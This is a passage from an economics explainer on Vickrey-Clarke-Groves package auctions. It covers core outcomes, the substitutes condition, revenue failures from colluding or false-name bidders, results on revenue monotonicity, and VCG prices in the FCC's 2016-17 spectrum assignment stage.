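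Bidder 1 violates this condition in the original example. If each licence costs 0.9, it buys both for a profit of 0.2. If the price of licence A rises to 1.2, the pair costs 2.1 and bidder 1 buys neither, so it drops licence B even though B's price has not changed. If it instead valued each licence at 1, it would still buy B.

Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if the items are substitutes for every bidder, w is bidder-submodular, and so the VCG outcome is in the core whoever takes part. The idea of the proof is as follows:

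1. If items are substitutes for each member of a group, they are substitutes for the group as a whole.
2. When a new member joins and takes some items, the effect on the others is like a rise in the price of those items. Since the items are substitutes, the others now want the remaining items more.
3. Giving up items therefore costs a larger group more than a smaller one.
4. A newcomer adds the value of what it receives minus what the group gives up to provide it, so it adds less to a larger group.

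For identical items, the substitutes condition is the same as Vickrey's assumption that each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before, so the auction he described in 1961 did not have this problem. The problem appeared when later economists extended the rule to bidders who could place any value on any package.

Can a weaker condition on individual bidders give the same guarantee? Ausubel and Milgrom show that it can't if

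- there are at least four possible bidders;
- there is a single unit of each item; and
- bidders might have any *additive* values, meaning that a package is worth the sum of its items.

Under these conditions, the VCG outcome is guaranteed to be in the core only if the items are substitutes under every possible valuation. If even one bidder might see some items as complements, the outcome can fall outside the core when the other bidders have additive values.

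The proof sets rivals' values close to the prices at which the bidder with complements would stop buying. In the two-licence case, bidder 1 is just willing to buy the pair when each licence costs 1. Suppose one rival values each licence at 1, and another values licence A at 1.5 and B at nothing. The efficient outcome gives A to the rival who values it at 1.5 and B to the other, for a total value of 2.5. Removing either winner lowers the total to 2, so each winner's profit is 0.5 and revenue is 1.5, less than the 2 that bidder 1 offered for the pair. The fourth bidder in the theorem is needed only when there are other items for sale, which it values at their prices.

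Even slight complementarity can push revenue below a losing bidder's offer. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom 2001) considers a bidder who values a pair of items at a small amount ε more than the two separately, and two rivals who each want a different item and value it at ε more than the first bidder does. If the first bidder values each licence alone at 1 and the pair at 2.1, the rivals bid 1.1 each and win. Revenue is 2, just below the first bidder's offer of 2.1. The theorem therefore shows that the seller has no guarantee, but not that the loss will be large. The size of the loss depends on how strong the complements are and who is bidding.

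These results are particularly awkward because complements are the main reason to allow package bids. A bidder who needs two licences but has to bid for them separately may win only one and pay for something it can't use. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a laboratory experiment that Cybernomics ran for the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 2000 to compare ascending auctions with and without package bids. As complementarities increased, efficiency fell markedly in the auction without package bids but hardly changed in the one with them. However, the package auction took about three times as many rounds and raised less revenue in every condition.

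Complements can also leave a market without prices for individual items that match supply to demand. Ausubel and Milgrom note that, when all additive values are possible, such prices are certain to exist only if the items are substitutes. But this problem and low VCG revenue do not always occur together. In the original two-licence example, any price from 1 to 2 per licence clears the market, yet VCG raises nothing. Now suppose there are only two bidders. The first values the pair at 2 and a single licence at nothing, and the second wants one licence at 1.5. Efficiency requires the first to win both. Each licence would have to cost at least 1.5 to deter the second bidder, but the first won't pay 3 for the pair, so no market-clearing prices exist. VCG sells the pair to the first bidder for 1.5, which is in the core.

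The substitutes theorem also assumes that bidders only buy. *Reallocative Auctions and Core Selection* (Rostek and Yoder, 2025) studies auctions of divisible goods in which bidders can also sell what they already hold, as when a government reallocates spectrum or water rights. In these auctions, substitutes are neither necessary nor sufficient for the VCG outcome to be in the core. The outcome can be outside the core even with one good and positive revenue, and inside it even when some bidders see the goods as complements. How much the bidders differ matters more. The outcome tends to fall outside the core when most of the gains come from trade that the bidders could already have done with each other, but it can lie inside when most come from the auctioneer's new supply.

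### A test for one set of values

An auction can produce a core outcome even if some bidders see the items as complements. Bikhchandani and Ostroy (2002), in *The Package Assignment Model*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for a given set of participants and values, known as *buyers are substitutes*. For every set K of bidders,

W − w(everyone except K) ≥ Σ (W − W₋ᵢ), summed over the bidders in K

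The left side is the value lost if the bidders in K all leave together. The right side adds up the value lost if each of them leaves alone, which is also their combined VCG profit. If that profit exceeds the left side, the remaining participants get less in total than they could create on their own, so they block the outcome.

In the original two-licence example, removing bidders 2 and 3 together lowers total value by only 2, because bidder 1 then takes the pair. Removing either one alone also lowers it by 2, so the separate losses sum to 4 and the condition fails. *Ascending Auctions and Linear Programming* (Bikhchandani, de Vries and colleagues, 2002) compares bidders who meet the condition to workers who are better off forming a union than bargaining separately with management. Bidders 2 and 3 are in the opposite position, because as a single unit they would contribute only 2 and would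 have to pay 2.

The result can also be interpreted in terms of prices. In *Duality in Combinatorial Auctions*, Bikhchandani and Ostroy allow prices to differ between buyers and between packages. VCG payments can then be equilibrium prices if and only if buyers are substitutes. In the original example, bidder 1 would want to buy the pair at any price below 2, so its equilibrium price for the pair must be at least 2. At that price, the seller would rather sell to bidder 1 than give the licences to the others for free, so payments of zero cannot be equilibrium prices.

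Buyers are substitutes whenever w is bidder-submodular, but they can also be substitutes when it is not. If a bidder 4 who also wants one licence at 2 joins the original example, any two of the three bidders who want a single licence can create the full value of 4, so no bidder's marginal contribution is above zero. The two winners pay 2 each and the seller collects 4, even though bidder 1 sees the licences as complements. But if any one of bidders 2, 3 and 4 does not bid, revenue falls to zero.

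For this reason, Ausubel and Milgrom think it can be misleading to stress that VCG sometimes works well with complements. A seller has to choose the rules before seeing the bids, and Bikhchandani and Ostroy's condition can only be checked once the values are known. That objection is weaker when the structure of the problem guarantees the stronger condition, bidder-submodularity. *Auction-based allocation of routes in capacity-constrained networks* (2026), for example, proves bidder-submodularity directly for a restricted model in which all the bidders' deliveries form a single flow through a network.

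### Zero revenue inside the core

Revenue can also be zero when the outcome is in the core, as in Maniyar's example of three identical licences and two buyers with values of 10 and 8. Each buyer's VCG profit equals all the value it could create with the seller, so no group can make all its members better off by trading among themselves.

The cause here is a lack of scarcity. *Core-competitive Auctions* shows that when k identical items are for sale and each bidder wants one, VCG revenue equals the core minimum, which is k times the (k + 1)th highest value. With three licences, revenue is three times the fourth-highest value, and here there is no fourth buyer. Adding one buyer would not raise revenue, but adding two, with values of 6 and 5, would raise it to 15.

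| Sale | Total value | Core minimum | VCG revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two licences; bidder 1 wants only the pair | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Two licences; bidder 1 values each at 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Three licences; two buyers with values of 10 and 8 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The two causes of zero revenue need different remedies. In the original two-licence example, charging core prices would raise at least 2 from the same bids. In the three-licence case, even core prices could be zero, so the seller would need to create scarcity or demand a share of the value. For example, selling only one of the three licences would raise 8 but reduce total value by 8.

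### A more equal division

Maniyar asks how to share the value as equally as possible between the seller and the buyers while staying in the core. The test of equality is *Lorenz dominance*. One division Lorenz-dominates another with the same total if its poorest participant gets at least as much, its two poorest together get at least as much, and so on. In the three-licence example, a division of 6 each dominates the VCG division of 0, 10 and 8, because the poorest participant gets 6 instead of 0 and the two poorest together get 12 instead of 8.

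Many divisions can't be ranked this way. Between (7, 1, 2) and (5, 5, 0), the poorest participant does better in the first, but the two poorest together do better in the second. Maniyar proves that if buyers are substitutes, the core nevertheless contains exactly one division that dominates all the others in it. Let mᵢ be buyer i's marginal contribution. The seller gets an amount σ and each buyer gets σ or mᵢ, whichever is smaller, where σ solves

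σ + Σ min(σ, mᵢ) = W

The formula is this simple because, when buyers are substitutes, the core limits each buyer's profit only by that buyer's marginal contribution. The most equal division therefore gives every buyer the same profit, except those whose marginal contribution is below that level, who get their marginal contribution.

In Maniyar's example with two different goods, the marginal contributions are 60, 10 and 0, and VCG revenue is 30. The equation becomes σ + σ + 10 + 0 = 100, so σ is 45. The first buyer now pays 15 instead of nothing, the second still pays 30, and the seller gets 45.

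Under this division, the seller never gets less than any buyer and always gets at least an equal share of the total. If VCG already gives the seller at least as much as every buyer, the two divisions are the same. For example, with one item and bids of 10 and 8, both give the seller 8 and the winner 2.

When buyers are not substitutes, a dominant division may or may not exist. In the original two-licence example, the dominant division gives 2 to the seller, nothing to bidder 1, and 1 each to bidders 2 and 3. VCG gives the same profits when bidder 1 values each licence at 1.

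### Why buyers would not report truthfully

An auction that used Maniyar's formula would give buyers a reason to lie. With three licences and true reports of 10 and 8, each participant gets 6, so the first buyer pays 4 and the second pays 2. If the first buyer instead reports a value of 4, the reported total falls to 12 and the formula gives each participant 4. The first buyer then pays nothing, because its share equals its reported value. It still wins a licence, because there is one to spare, and its true profit rises from 6 to 10.

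In this example, a buyer pays nothing if it reports at most half of what the other buyer reports. Each buyer would therefore want to undercut the other, which would push both reports and the seller's revenue towards zero.

In general, no other payment rule can avoid this problem. A core outcome never makes anyone worse off than staying out or requires the seller to pay a buyer. As the first section explained, if zero values are possible and the set of values is smoothly connected, VCG is the only efficient and truthful mechanism that meets these conditions. Rostek and Yoder extend this to their setting, where any truthful auction that always selects a core outcome must produce the same outcome as VCG. Maniyar's division can therefore be truthful only if it matches VCG for every possible set of values, which would require VCG revenue to be at least as large as every buyer's profit in each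 case.

Maniyar instead proposes a bargaining game. The goods go to the buyers who value them most, and the seller then proposes how to divide the total value. The buyers respond in turn, and any buyer who rejects the proposal leaves with an exit payment while bargaining continues among the rest. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response at every stage, the result is the Lorenz-dominant division. But the game assumes that everyone knows the total value and each buyer's marginal contribution, and the exit payments depend on them. A seller who runs an auction because it does not know the buyers' values could not use this game.

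## When an extra bidder lowers revenue: new entrants, colluding losers and false names

An extra bidder never lowers the price in a single-item auction, but can reduce revenue to zero in the two-licence auction. Suppose there are only two bidders, and bidder 1 offers 2 billion dollars for the pair while bidder 2 offers 2 billion for one licence. They tie, and the winner pays 2 billion. If bidder 3 then offers 2 billion for the other licence, bidders 2 and 3 win and pay nothing.

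Revenue falls steadily as bidder 3's bid rises. If bidder 3 offers b billion, with b between 0 and 2, bidder 3 pays nothing and bidder 2 pays 2 − b billion, because bidder 3's bid counts towards outbidding bidder 1.

VCG gives a newcomer a profit equal to the amount it adds to total value, so the seller and the existing bidders have the same total to share as before. Revenue therefore rises by whatever amount the existing bidders' combined profit falls. Usually that profit does fall, because the newcomer competes with the existing bidders. But here bidder 2's profit rises from 0 to 2 billion, so revenue falls by 2 billion.

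A seller who foresees this has a reason to disqualify bidder 3. Doing so would bring in 2 billion but reduce total value by the same amount.

### Losing bidders who win together

Now suppose that bidders 2 and 3 value a licence at only 0.5 billion each. If everyone bids truthfully, bidder 1 wins the pair and pays 1 billion. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that bidders 2 and 3 can do better if each bids 2 billion, because they then win the licences and pay nothing. Each gains 0.5 billion, the seller loses 1 billion, and total value falls from 2 billion to 1 billion.

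Losing bidders can't do this when only one item is for sale, because whichever of them wins it must pay at least the highest bid from outside the group.

Bidders 2 and 3 must exaggerate a lot to profit. If both bid x billion, with x between 1 and 2, they win and pay 2 − x billion each, so they profit only if x is above 1.5. Bidding far more than 2 billion does not raise their payments, and it protects them if they have underestimated bidder 1's offer. The main danger is another bidder who wants a single licence. If that bidder offered 0.7 billion for either one, bidders 2 and 3 would each pay 0.7 billion and lose 0.2 billion.

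Bidder 2 also depends on bidder 3 to keep its bid high. If bidder 3 went back to bidding 0.5 billion, both would still win, but bidder 2 would pay 1.5 billion. Bidder 3 would gain nothing by this, since it pays nothing either way.

### One bidder under two names

A firm can carry out the same scheme without a partner. Ausubel and Milgrom replace bidders 2 and 3 with a firm that values one licence at 0.5 billion and the pair at 1 billion. The firm loses to bidder 1 if it bids under its own name. If it registers as two firms and bids 2 billion for a licence under each name, it wins both and pays nothing. A bid placed under an additional identity is called a *false-name bid*.

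A bidder that would have won anyway can use false names to pay less. In an example from *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002), one bidder values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, and a rival offers 12 for the pair. Under one name, the bidder pays 12. If it uses two names and bids 7 for a different good under each, it pays 12 − 7 = 5 under each name, or 10 in total. Bidding 12 under each name would reduce the total to zero.

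Yokoo and colleagues focused on internet auctions, where a bidder may need only another email address to create a new identity. A government that checks who owns each applicant is less vulnerable to false names, but these checks do not stop separate firms from colluding.

The price difference also discourages mergers. Bidders 2 and 3, who each value a licence at 2 billion, pay nothing as separate firms but would pay 2 billion as one. Suppose merging would raise the value of the pair of licences from 4 billion to 4 + X billion. Ausubel and Milgrom show that the firms would gain from merging before the auction only if X were more than 2. A merger that added 1 billion in value would therefore not go ahead, even if every bidder were honest.

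### How much damage a few bids can do

Conitzer and Sandholm studied the problem for any number of items in *Revenue failures and collusion in combinatorial auctions and exchanges with VCG payments* (2004) and *Failures of the VCG mechanism in combinatorial auctions and exchanges* (2006). They took the bids of some bidders, the noncolluders (or outsiders), as given and asked how bad the remaining bidders, the colluders, could make the outcome for the auctioneer. The answers apply equally to honest newcomers whose values match the colluders' bids, because VCG payments depend only on the bids.

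| Setting | What the colluders can achieve | When it is possible | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling; items may go unsold | All the items for free | The colluders can divide the items so that no outside bid is for items in only one colluder's share | NP-complete, even with two colluders |
| Buying; the buyer may discard extras | N each, where N is the cost of buying everything from outsiders | The colluders can divide the items so that outsiders would charge at least N for any one share | NP-complete, even with two colluders |
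| Selling; every item must go to someone | Any sum they like, paid to each of them | The colluders can divide the items so that no combination of outside bids covers any one share exactly | NP-complete, even with two colluders |
| Exchange with at least two goods | Any sum they like, paid to each of two colluders | Always | Nothing to check |

*NP-complete* problems are a large family of hard problems. A method that solved any one of them in polynomial time would solve them all, and nobody has found one.

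Suppose a seller offers two items and two bidders each bid N for the pair, so that one of them wins and pays N. If two more bidders offer N + 1 for one item each, they win and pay nothing. The seller's revenue falls from N to zero, even though two bidders are competing directly for the pair.

Each colluder bids an enormous amount for its own share, and together they get everything for free. If one of them withdrew, every outsider would still need an item from another colluder's share, so no outsider could win. The withdrawal would help no one else, so the colluder pays nothing. It also would not gain by trying to win another colluder's items, because it would have to pay for displacing that colluder's bid.

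For example, suppose there are three items, A, B and C, and outsiders bid on each pair of items. Two colluders can't get all three items for free, because one of them must take at least two, and an outsider wants that pair. Three colluders can get them all for free by taking one item each.

Conitzer and Sandholm note that because the general problem is difficult, colluders may not find a suitable division, but a seller can't easily rule one out either. In a small auction the difficulty offers no protection, since the colluders can try every division. A seller also shouldn't be reassured if the condition fails. In the two-licence auction, an outside bid of one cent for licence A alone makes it fail, but the colluders would then pay only one cent instead of nothing.

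Conitzer and Sandholm compare this with a first-price auction. If N is at least 9 and the four bidders know one another's values, expected revenue is at least N/8 in every equilibrium. The proof supposes that it is lower and derives a contradiction:

1. Revenue would then be below N/4 at least half the time, so anyone could win both items at least half the time by bidding N/4 for the pair.
2. That would give any of the bidders an expected profit of at least ½ × (N − N/4) = 3N/8.
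3. Only one of the two bidders for the pair and the bidder for the first item can win at a time. At least one of these three therefore wins no more than a third of the time and expects a profit of at most (N + 1)/3.
4. Since this is less than 3N/8, that bidder would do better to switch to the bid of N/4.

A guarantee of N/8 is weak, but VCG revenue from the same values is zero.

**Buying.** Suppose a buyer needs m items and two suppliers each offer to provide all of them for N. VCG pays the winner N. If m more suppliers then offer one item each at no charge, they all win. Without any one of them, the buyer would have to go back to a supplier of the full set, so each receives N and the buyer pays mN. In a first-price auction with known values, the buyer would pay at most N in any equilibrium in which bidders do not randomise. Some equilibria with randomised bids have arbitrarily high expected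 payments. (A later section looks at overpayment in buying.)

Collusion among suppliers can be harder to sustain than collusion among buyers. Each colluder offers its share for nothing, but providing it may cost the colluder money. If outsiders would provide part of that share for less than it costs the colluder, the colluder gains by leaving that part out of its offer, because its payment falls only by what the outsiders charge. The agreement therefore holds only if no colluder's share contains such a part.

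Two bidders again offer N for a pair of items, but now the seller must sell every item. Two more bidders offer N + M for one item each, and they win. If either dropped out, nobody would take its item separately, so the seller would have to sell the pair for N. Each newcomer therefore raises the other bidders' total value from N to N + M, and VCG pays each newcomer M. A first-price auction would bring in N if bidders know one another's values and do not randomise their bids.

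Colluders who care only about their combined takings have a much easier condition to meet. They can extract any sum if there is an item that no outsider bids for on its own. One colluder bids zero for that item and another bids an enormous amount for everything else. The first colluder then seems indispensable, because the mechanism could not accept the enormous bid without the zero bid.

In an exchange, where participants can both buy and sell, two colluders can always extract as much money as they like from VCG. Suppose outsiders offer to sell 10 units of wheat and 10 of maize. One colluder offers 11 units of maize and asks for 11 of wheat, the other offers the reverse, and each claims that its trade is worth a huge sum. Outsiders can't supply 11 units of either crop, so neither trade is possible without the other colluder, and VCG therefore pays both colluders a huge sum. With first-price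 payment, each colluder would have to pay the amount it claimed.

### Why substitutes prevent these failures

The problems in the two-licence auction disappear if bidder 1 values each licence at 1 billion instead of wanting only the pair. Bidder 3's arrival then raises revenue from 1 billion to 2 billion. Colluders who value a licence at 0.5 billion could still win by bidding 2 billion each, but each would pay 1 billion. A firm bidding under two names would also pay 1 billion per licence.

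Ausubel and Milgrom prove a general version of this. If there is a single unit of each item, and bidders might have any additive values, the following statements are equivalent:

- The items are substitutes for every bidder under all of its possible values.
- Adding a bidder never lowers revenue or raises an existing bidder's profit.
- No bidder can ever gain by bidding under several names.
- No group of losing bidders can ever gain by misreporting together.

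When goods are substitutes, coalition values are bidder-submodular. A newcomer therefore can't raise an existing bidder's profit, so the seller's revenue can't fall.

The proof for false names and colluding losers uses the fact that when items are substitutes, losing some of them makes the rest more valuable to bidders outside the scheme. A firm that wins several items under different names therefore pays at least as much in total as it would have paid for them under one name. Similarly, a losing bidder who wins an item through collusion pays at least what it would have had to pay to win it alone, which is no less than the item is worth to it.

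The equivalence also means that if even one bidder might see some items as complements, each failure can occur when the other bidders have certain values. The proof requires at least four bidders for collusion among losers and three for the other failures.

Winners can still collude when the goods are substitutes. Yokoo and colleagues give an example with two bidders and two goods, A and B. Bidder 1 values A at 10 and B at 9, bidder 2 values A at 9 and B at 10, and each values the pair at 18. If both bid truthfully, each wins its preferred good, pays 8 and makes a profit of 2. If each pretends to have no use for the other good, each pays nothing and makes a profit of 10.

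*Revenue Monotonicity Under Misspecified Bidders* (2020) deals with sales in which each bidder either wins or loses and only certain groups can win together. Removing a member from one of these groups always leaves a group that can win. Adding a bidder never lowers VCG revenue if the groups form a *matroid*, meaning that a smaller group can always add some member of a larger one and still be able to win. If the groups don't form a matroid, adding some bidder lowers revenue even when every bidder bids exactly 1. The groups in the original two-licence auction don't form a matroid, because bidder 1 could win alone and bidders 2 and 3 could win together, but neither of them could win alongside bidder 1.

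### Raising a bid is different from adding a bidder

Even when items are substitutes, revenue can fall as bids rise. *Revenue Non-monotonicity in Matching Markets* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example with two items and two *unit-demand* buyers, who each have use for only one item, so the items are substitutes for them. The example contradicts Ausubel and Milgrom, who also write, less formally, that revenue can't fall as "the amounts bid" rise when items are substitutes.

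| | Value of item 1 | Value of item 2 | VCG revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | 2 | 0 | |
| Buyer B, at first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Buyer B, after raising its bid | 1 | 2 | 0 |

At first, both buyers want item 1, so buyer A wins it and pays buyer B's bid of 1. When buyer B raises its bid for item 2 from 0 to 2, it wins that item and no longer competes for item 1. Neither buyer's win now reduces what the other gets, so both pay nothing.

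This does not contradict Ausubel and Milgrom's theorem, which covers only added bidders. With buyer A alone, revenue would be zero. Adding buyer B would raise it to 1 under B's original values and leave it at zero under B's new values. When the items are substitutes, a new buyer can only add competition, but a buyer who is already present can raise its bid for one item and stop competing for another.

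The distinction between raising a bid and adding a bidder doesn't matter when each bidder wants only one particular package. Raising such a bidder's value from zero then has the same effect as adding a bidder, so the two-licence example illustrates both failures. Hartline's conclusion that falling revenue is not a consequence of complements is correct for raised bids, but complements are still the cause when bidders are added.

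With unit-demand buyers, VCG charges the lowest *Walrasian prices*, which are prices at which every buyer can have a favourite item and unsold items cost nothing. Hartline shows that even at the highest such prices, revenue can fall when a buyer's value rises. Suppose buyer A values both items at zero, and buyer B values item 1 at 1 and item 2 at zero. The highest Walrasian price for item 1 is 1. If buyer B's value for item 2 also rises to 1, buyer B still wants only one item and nobody will pay for the other, so one item must be free. Buyer B will then not pay for either item, and revenue falls from 1 to 0.

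### Other truthful auctions fail too

Rastegari, Condon and Leyton-Brown (2011) call an auction *revenue monotonic* if adding a bidder never lowers its revenue. Their paper, *Revenue monotonicity in deterministic, dominant-strategy combinatorial auctions*, shows that a broad class of truthful auctions, including some less efficient than VCG, is not revenue monotonic.

One auction in this class ranks bids by price per item, from highest to lowest, and accepts each bid that does not clash with one it has already accepted. Each winner pays the lowest bid with which it would still have won. Suppose bidder 1 offers 5 for item A, bidder 2 offers 4 for A and B together, and bidder 3 offers 3 for item B. The prices per item are 5, 2 and 3, so bidders 1 and 3 win. Each could have bid almost nothing and still won, because the other's bid blocks bidder 2, so revenue is zero. Without bidder 1, bidder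 3 would still win but would pay bidder 2's price per item, so revenue would be 2.

The theorem applies to auctions with at least two items and at least three possible bidders. It needs only the simplest kind of bidder, one who wants a single package that the auctioneer already knows and who reports only its value. No auction can be revenue monotonic if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is truthful and does not use chance.
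- Losing bidders pay nothing.
- Any bidder can win its package by bidding enough.
- It is *weakly maximal* with respect to at least two bidders.

Weak maximality is a mild requirement not to waste items. For each bidder and item, there must be some finite amount that works like a reserve price. If a losing bidder values the item above that amount, the auction must not withhold the item or give it to someone who has no use for it. The amount may depend on who takes part and which packages they want, but not on the bids. Every efficient auction meets this condition, and so do many inefficient ones.

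In the proof, bidder 1 again wants item A, bidder 2 wants both items and bidder 3 wants item B. Suppose the amounts in the weak-maximality condition are below 1.

1. Set bidder 2's bid high enough to beat a bid of 3 from bidder 3 when bidder 1 is absent. Set the bids of bidders 1 and 3 higher still, so that bidder 1 would win even if bidder 3 bid only 1, bidder 3 would win even if bidder 1 bid only 1, and either would beat bidder 2 alone.
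2. Suppose bidder 3 did bid only 1. Bidder 1 would win item A, which would leave bidder 2 with no use for item B. Weak maximality would then require the auction to give B to bidder 3.
3. In a truthful auction of this kind, a winner pays the lowest bid with which it would have won. Bidder 3 therefore pays at most 1. The same argument applies to bidder 1, so revenue is at most 2.
4. Without bidder 1, bidder 3 still wins, but a bid of 3 would not have been enough. It pays at least 3, so revenue is higher than with all three bidders.

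Replacing 3 with a large enough number makes the difference as large as desired. Rastegari and colleagues leave open how often such bids will occur.

Adding an item can also lower VCG revenue, by a similar argument. Suppose bidder 1 wants A and C together, bidder 2 wants A and B together, and bidder 3 wants only B. Each bidder values what they want at 2. Bidders 1 and 3 win and pay nothing. If the seller withdraws C, bidder 1 has no reason to bid, bidders 2 and 3 compete for B, and revenue is 2.

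An auction can be revenue monotonic if it violates one of the theorem's conditions. For example, a second-price auction that sells all the items as one lot violates weak maximality, because the winner may receive items that only a losing bidder wants.

Another way is to choose winners partly at random. *Stepwise Randomized Combinatorial Auctions Achieve Revenue Monotonicity* (2008), by the same three researchers, describes truthful auctions in which adding a bidder never lowers expected revenue. A higher bid raises a bidder's chance of winning in steps but need not guarantee a win. If a high enough bid had to guarantee one, the impossibility result would apply again. In the auction from *Randomized Revenue Monotone Mechanisms for Online Advertising* (2015), expected revenue also never falls when a bidder raises its bid, but in the worst case the auction achieves only a third of the greatest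 total value.

Even an auction that gives up truthfulness can lose revenue when a bidder joins. Rastegari and colleagues report a result by Robert Day and Paul Milgrom that core-selecting auctions are revenue monotonic if they charge the core minimum and bidders follow a particular best-response strategy. But *Core-selecting package auctions* (2010) shows that with three or more items and general preferences, no core-selecting auction that chooses a bidder-optimal outcome is revenue monotonic. (An outcome is bidder-optimal if no other core outcome is at least as good for every bidder and better for some.) Auctions that choose bidder-optimal core outcomes are revenue monotonic when there are only two items or when coalition values are submodular.

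### No efficient package auction is safe from false names

An auction is *false-name-proof* if bidding truthfully under one name is always a best choice, even for a bidder who could use several. Todo et al. (2010) show that a single-item auction is false-name-proof essentially when it is truthful and revenue monotonic. They also show that, under a minor condition, no package auction can be both false-name-proof and revenue monotonic.

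Yokoo and colleagues prove that no package auction is both efficient and false-name-proof. Their argument works for any payment rule, and it can be followed with numbers:

1. Bidder 1 values item A at 10, bidder 3 values item B at 10, and bidder 2 values only the pair, at 12. Efficiency requires bidders 1 and 3 to win. Either would still have won with any bid above 2, so in a truthful auction each pays at most 2.
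2. Now replace bidders 1 and 3 with one bidder who values each item at 10 and the pair at 20. It could pose as both of them and pay at most 4. If the auction is false-name-proof, it must therefore pay at most 4 under its own name.
3. Finally, suppose this bidder values each item at only 4 and the pair at 8. Efficiency requires bidder 2 to win. But by reporting 10 for each item, the bidder would get both for at most 4 and make a profit of at least 4. The auction therefore isn't truthful.

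VCG avoids the problem when the coalition values are bidder-submodular. Yokoo and colleagues require this of the reported values as well as the true ones, because otherwise one bidder's false report could make it profitable for another to bid under false names.

Allowing some inefficiency does not necessarily help. Rastegari and colleagues extend the impossibility to every auction covered by their theorem. In the example from their proof, bidder 1's arrival lowers the seller's revenue, and bidder 3 can gain by also bidding under a second name as bidder 1.

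## VCG prices in a real spectrum auction: the FCC's 2016-17 assignment stage

The two-licence auction was only a theoretical example when Ausubel and Milgrom published it. Real cases appeared in the Broadcast Incentive Auction of 2016–17, in which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought spectrum from television stations and sold it mainly for mobile broadband. In *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction* (2017), Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov identify three cases in which the winners paid nothing despite a competing offer, and they know of no earlier ones. All three economists worked on the auction, and the FCC hired their company to build its software.

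### First how many blocks, then which ones

The FCC divided the country into 416 areas and eventually offered seven blocks of spectrum in each, labelled A to G from the lowest frequency to the highest. It sold all but 136 of the 2,912 blocks. In the main stage, bidders said only how many blocks they wanted in each area at the current price. The price rose wherever they wanted more blocks than were available.

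The assignment stage then decided which blocks each winner received. A company that had won three blocks in an area was certain to get three, but it could bid for the ones it preferred. The FCC's rules (2017) gave the highest priority to *contiguous* (adjacent) blocks. With seven adjoining blocks on sale, the FCC could guarantee every winner contiguous blocks.

Bidding in the assignment stage was optional, and 18 of the 50 winners made no bids. The FCC chose the arrangement with the highest total bid and charged VCG prices. It grouped areas where the same companies had won the same numbers of blocks, so it needed only 228 assignment auctions.

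### How bids of $12.2 million raised nothing

One of these auctions covered DeKalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin. Dish Network had won one block there, and T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular had won three each. The table shows their bids in millions of dollars, excluding bids for positions that no contiguous arrangement allowed.

| Dish | T-Mobile | U.S. Cellular |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0 | ABC: 0.4 | ABC: 0 |
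| D: 0 | BCD: 3.5 | BCD: 0 |
| G: 0.237 | DEF: 0.01 | DEF: 4.0 |
| | EFG: 0 | EFG: 8.7 |

Only six arrangements keep each set of three blocks together. To calculate T-Mobile's price, the mechanism leaves out T-Mobile's bids but still gives it three adjoining blocks, because it won those in the main stage. It calculates U.S. Cellular's price the same way. The next table gives the total bid for each arrangement.

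| Dish | T-Mobile | U.S. Cellular | All bids | Without T-Mobile's bids | Without U.S. Cellular's bids | Without either company's bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | BCD | EFG | 12.2 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 0 |
| A | EFG | BCD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | ABC | EFG | 9.1 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | EFG | ABC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | ABC | DEF | 4.637 | 4.237 | 0.637 | 0.237 |
| G | DEF | ABC | 0.247 | 0.237 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

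The first arrangement wins with a total of 12.2. Without T-Mobile's bids, the best total is 8.7, which the other two already get in the winning arrangement, so T-Mobile pays nothing. Without U.S. Cellular's bids, the best total is 3.5, which the other two already get, so U.S. Cellular pays nothing. Dish pays nothing because the others would have got the same blocks without its bids.

Dish would have received block G only if neither of the other companies had bid. Moving Dish from A to G means moving T-Mobile from BCD to ABC and U.S. Cellular from EFG to DEF. By their bids, the move would cost T-Mobile $3.1 million and U.S. Cellular $4.7 million, while Dish would gain $0.237 million. Either loss alone exceeds Dish's gain, so neither company is pivotal.

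Dish therefore corresponds to bidder 1 in the two-licence auction, and the other two companies correspond to bidders 2 and 3. Each of these two pays only the amount, if any, by which Dish's gain exceeds the other's loss. Dish could have raised its bid for G to 3.1 million, 13 times its actual bid, and revenue would still have been zero.

This result depended on the contiguity rule. If U.S. Cellular could have received A, E and F after bidding nothing, Dish could have had block G while T-Mobile kept BCD. U.S. Cellular would then have had to pay Dish's $237,000 to keep EFG.

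Ausubel and colleagues calculate that core prices would have raised the same 237,000 dollars, about 2% of the 12.2 million that the two large winners bid. Competitive prices could not have captured most of the 12.2 million because T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular wanted different parts of the band and only Dish's small bid competed with theirs.

Maniyar points out that the government and Dish would both have gained if the government had sold block G to Dish for anything less than Dish's bid. But that sale would have moved both of the other companies and reduced total value by about $7.6 million, while giving Dish and the government a combined gain of at most $237,000. Charging the two winners $237,000 would have removed the incentive for this sale without moving anyone.

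### The shortfall across all the areas

Ausubel and colleagues treated bids as true values and found that VCG payments would have been below the core minimum in 38 of the 228 assignment auctions. VCG revenue would have been zero in three of those 38.

| | Revenue from the same bids |
|---|---|
| VCG prices | $135,930,632 |
| Core prices | $140,342,331 |
| Difference | $4,411,699 |

Core prices would have raised about 3% more than VCG prices. The shortfall averaged about 116,000 dollars across the 38 auctions and was roughly twice that for DeKalb and Kenosha. Maniyar cites Ausubel and Baranov's later paper on the auction, *The VCG mechanism, the core, and assignment stages in auctions* (2026), for the same three zero-revenue cases.

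The assignment stage brought in only 0.7% of the FCC's revenue from selling the spectrum. Ausubel and colleagues take this as a sign that bidders saw the seven blocks as nearly equivalent, which would justify selling them as interchangeable units in the main stage. That inference is weak, because VCG payments measure conflict between bidders, not how much they care about the result. In DeKalb and Kenosha, U.S. Cellular bid $8.7 million for one position and nothing for another, yet the payments were zero. The 18 winners who made no bids are better evidence that many companies did not mind which blocks they got.

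### Why the FCC wanted the money in the main stage

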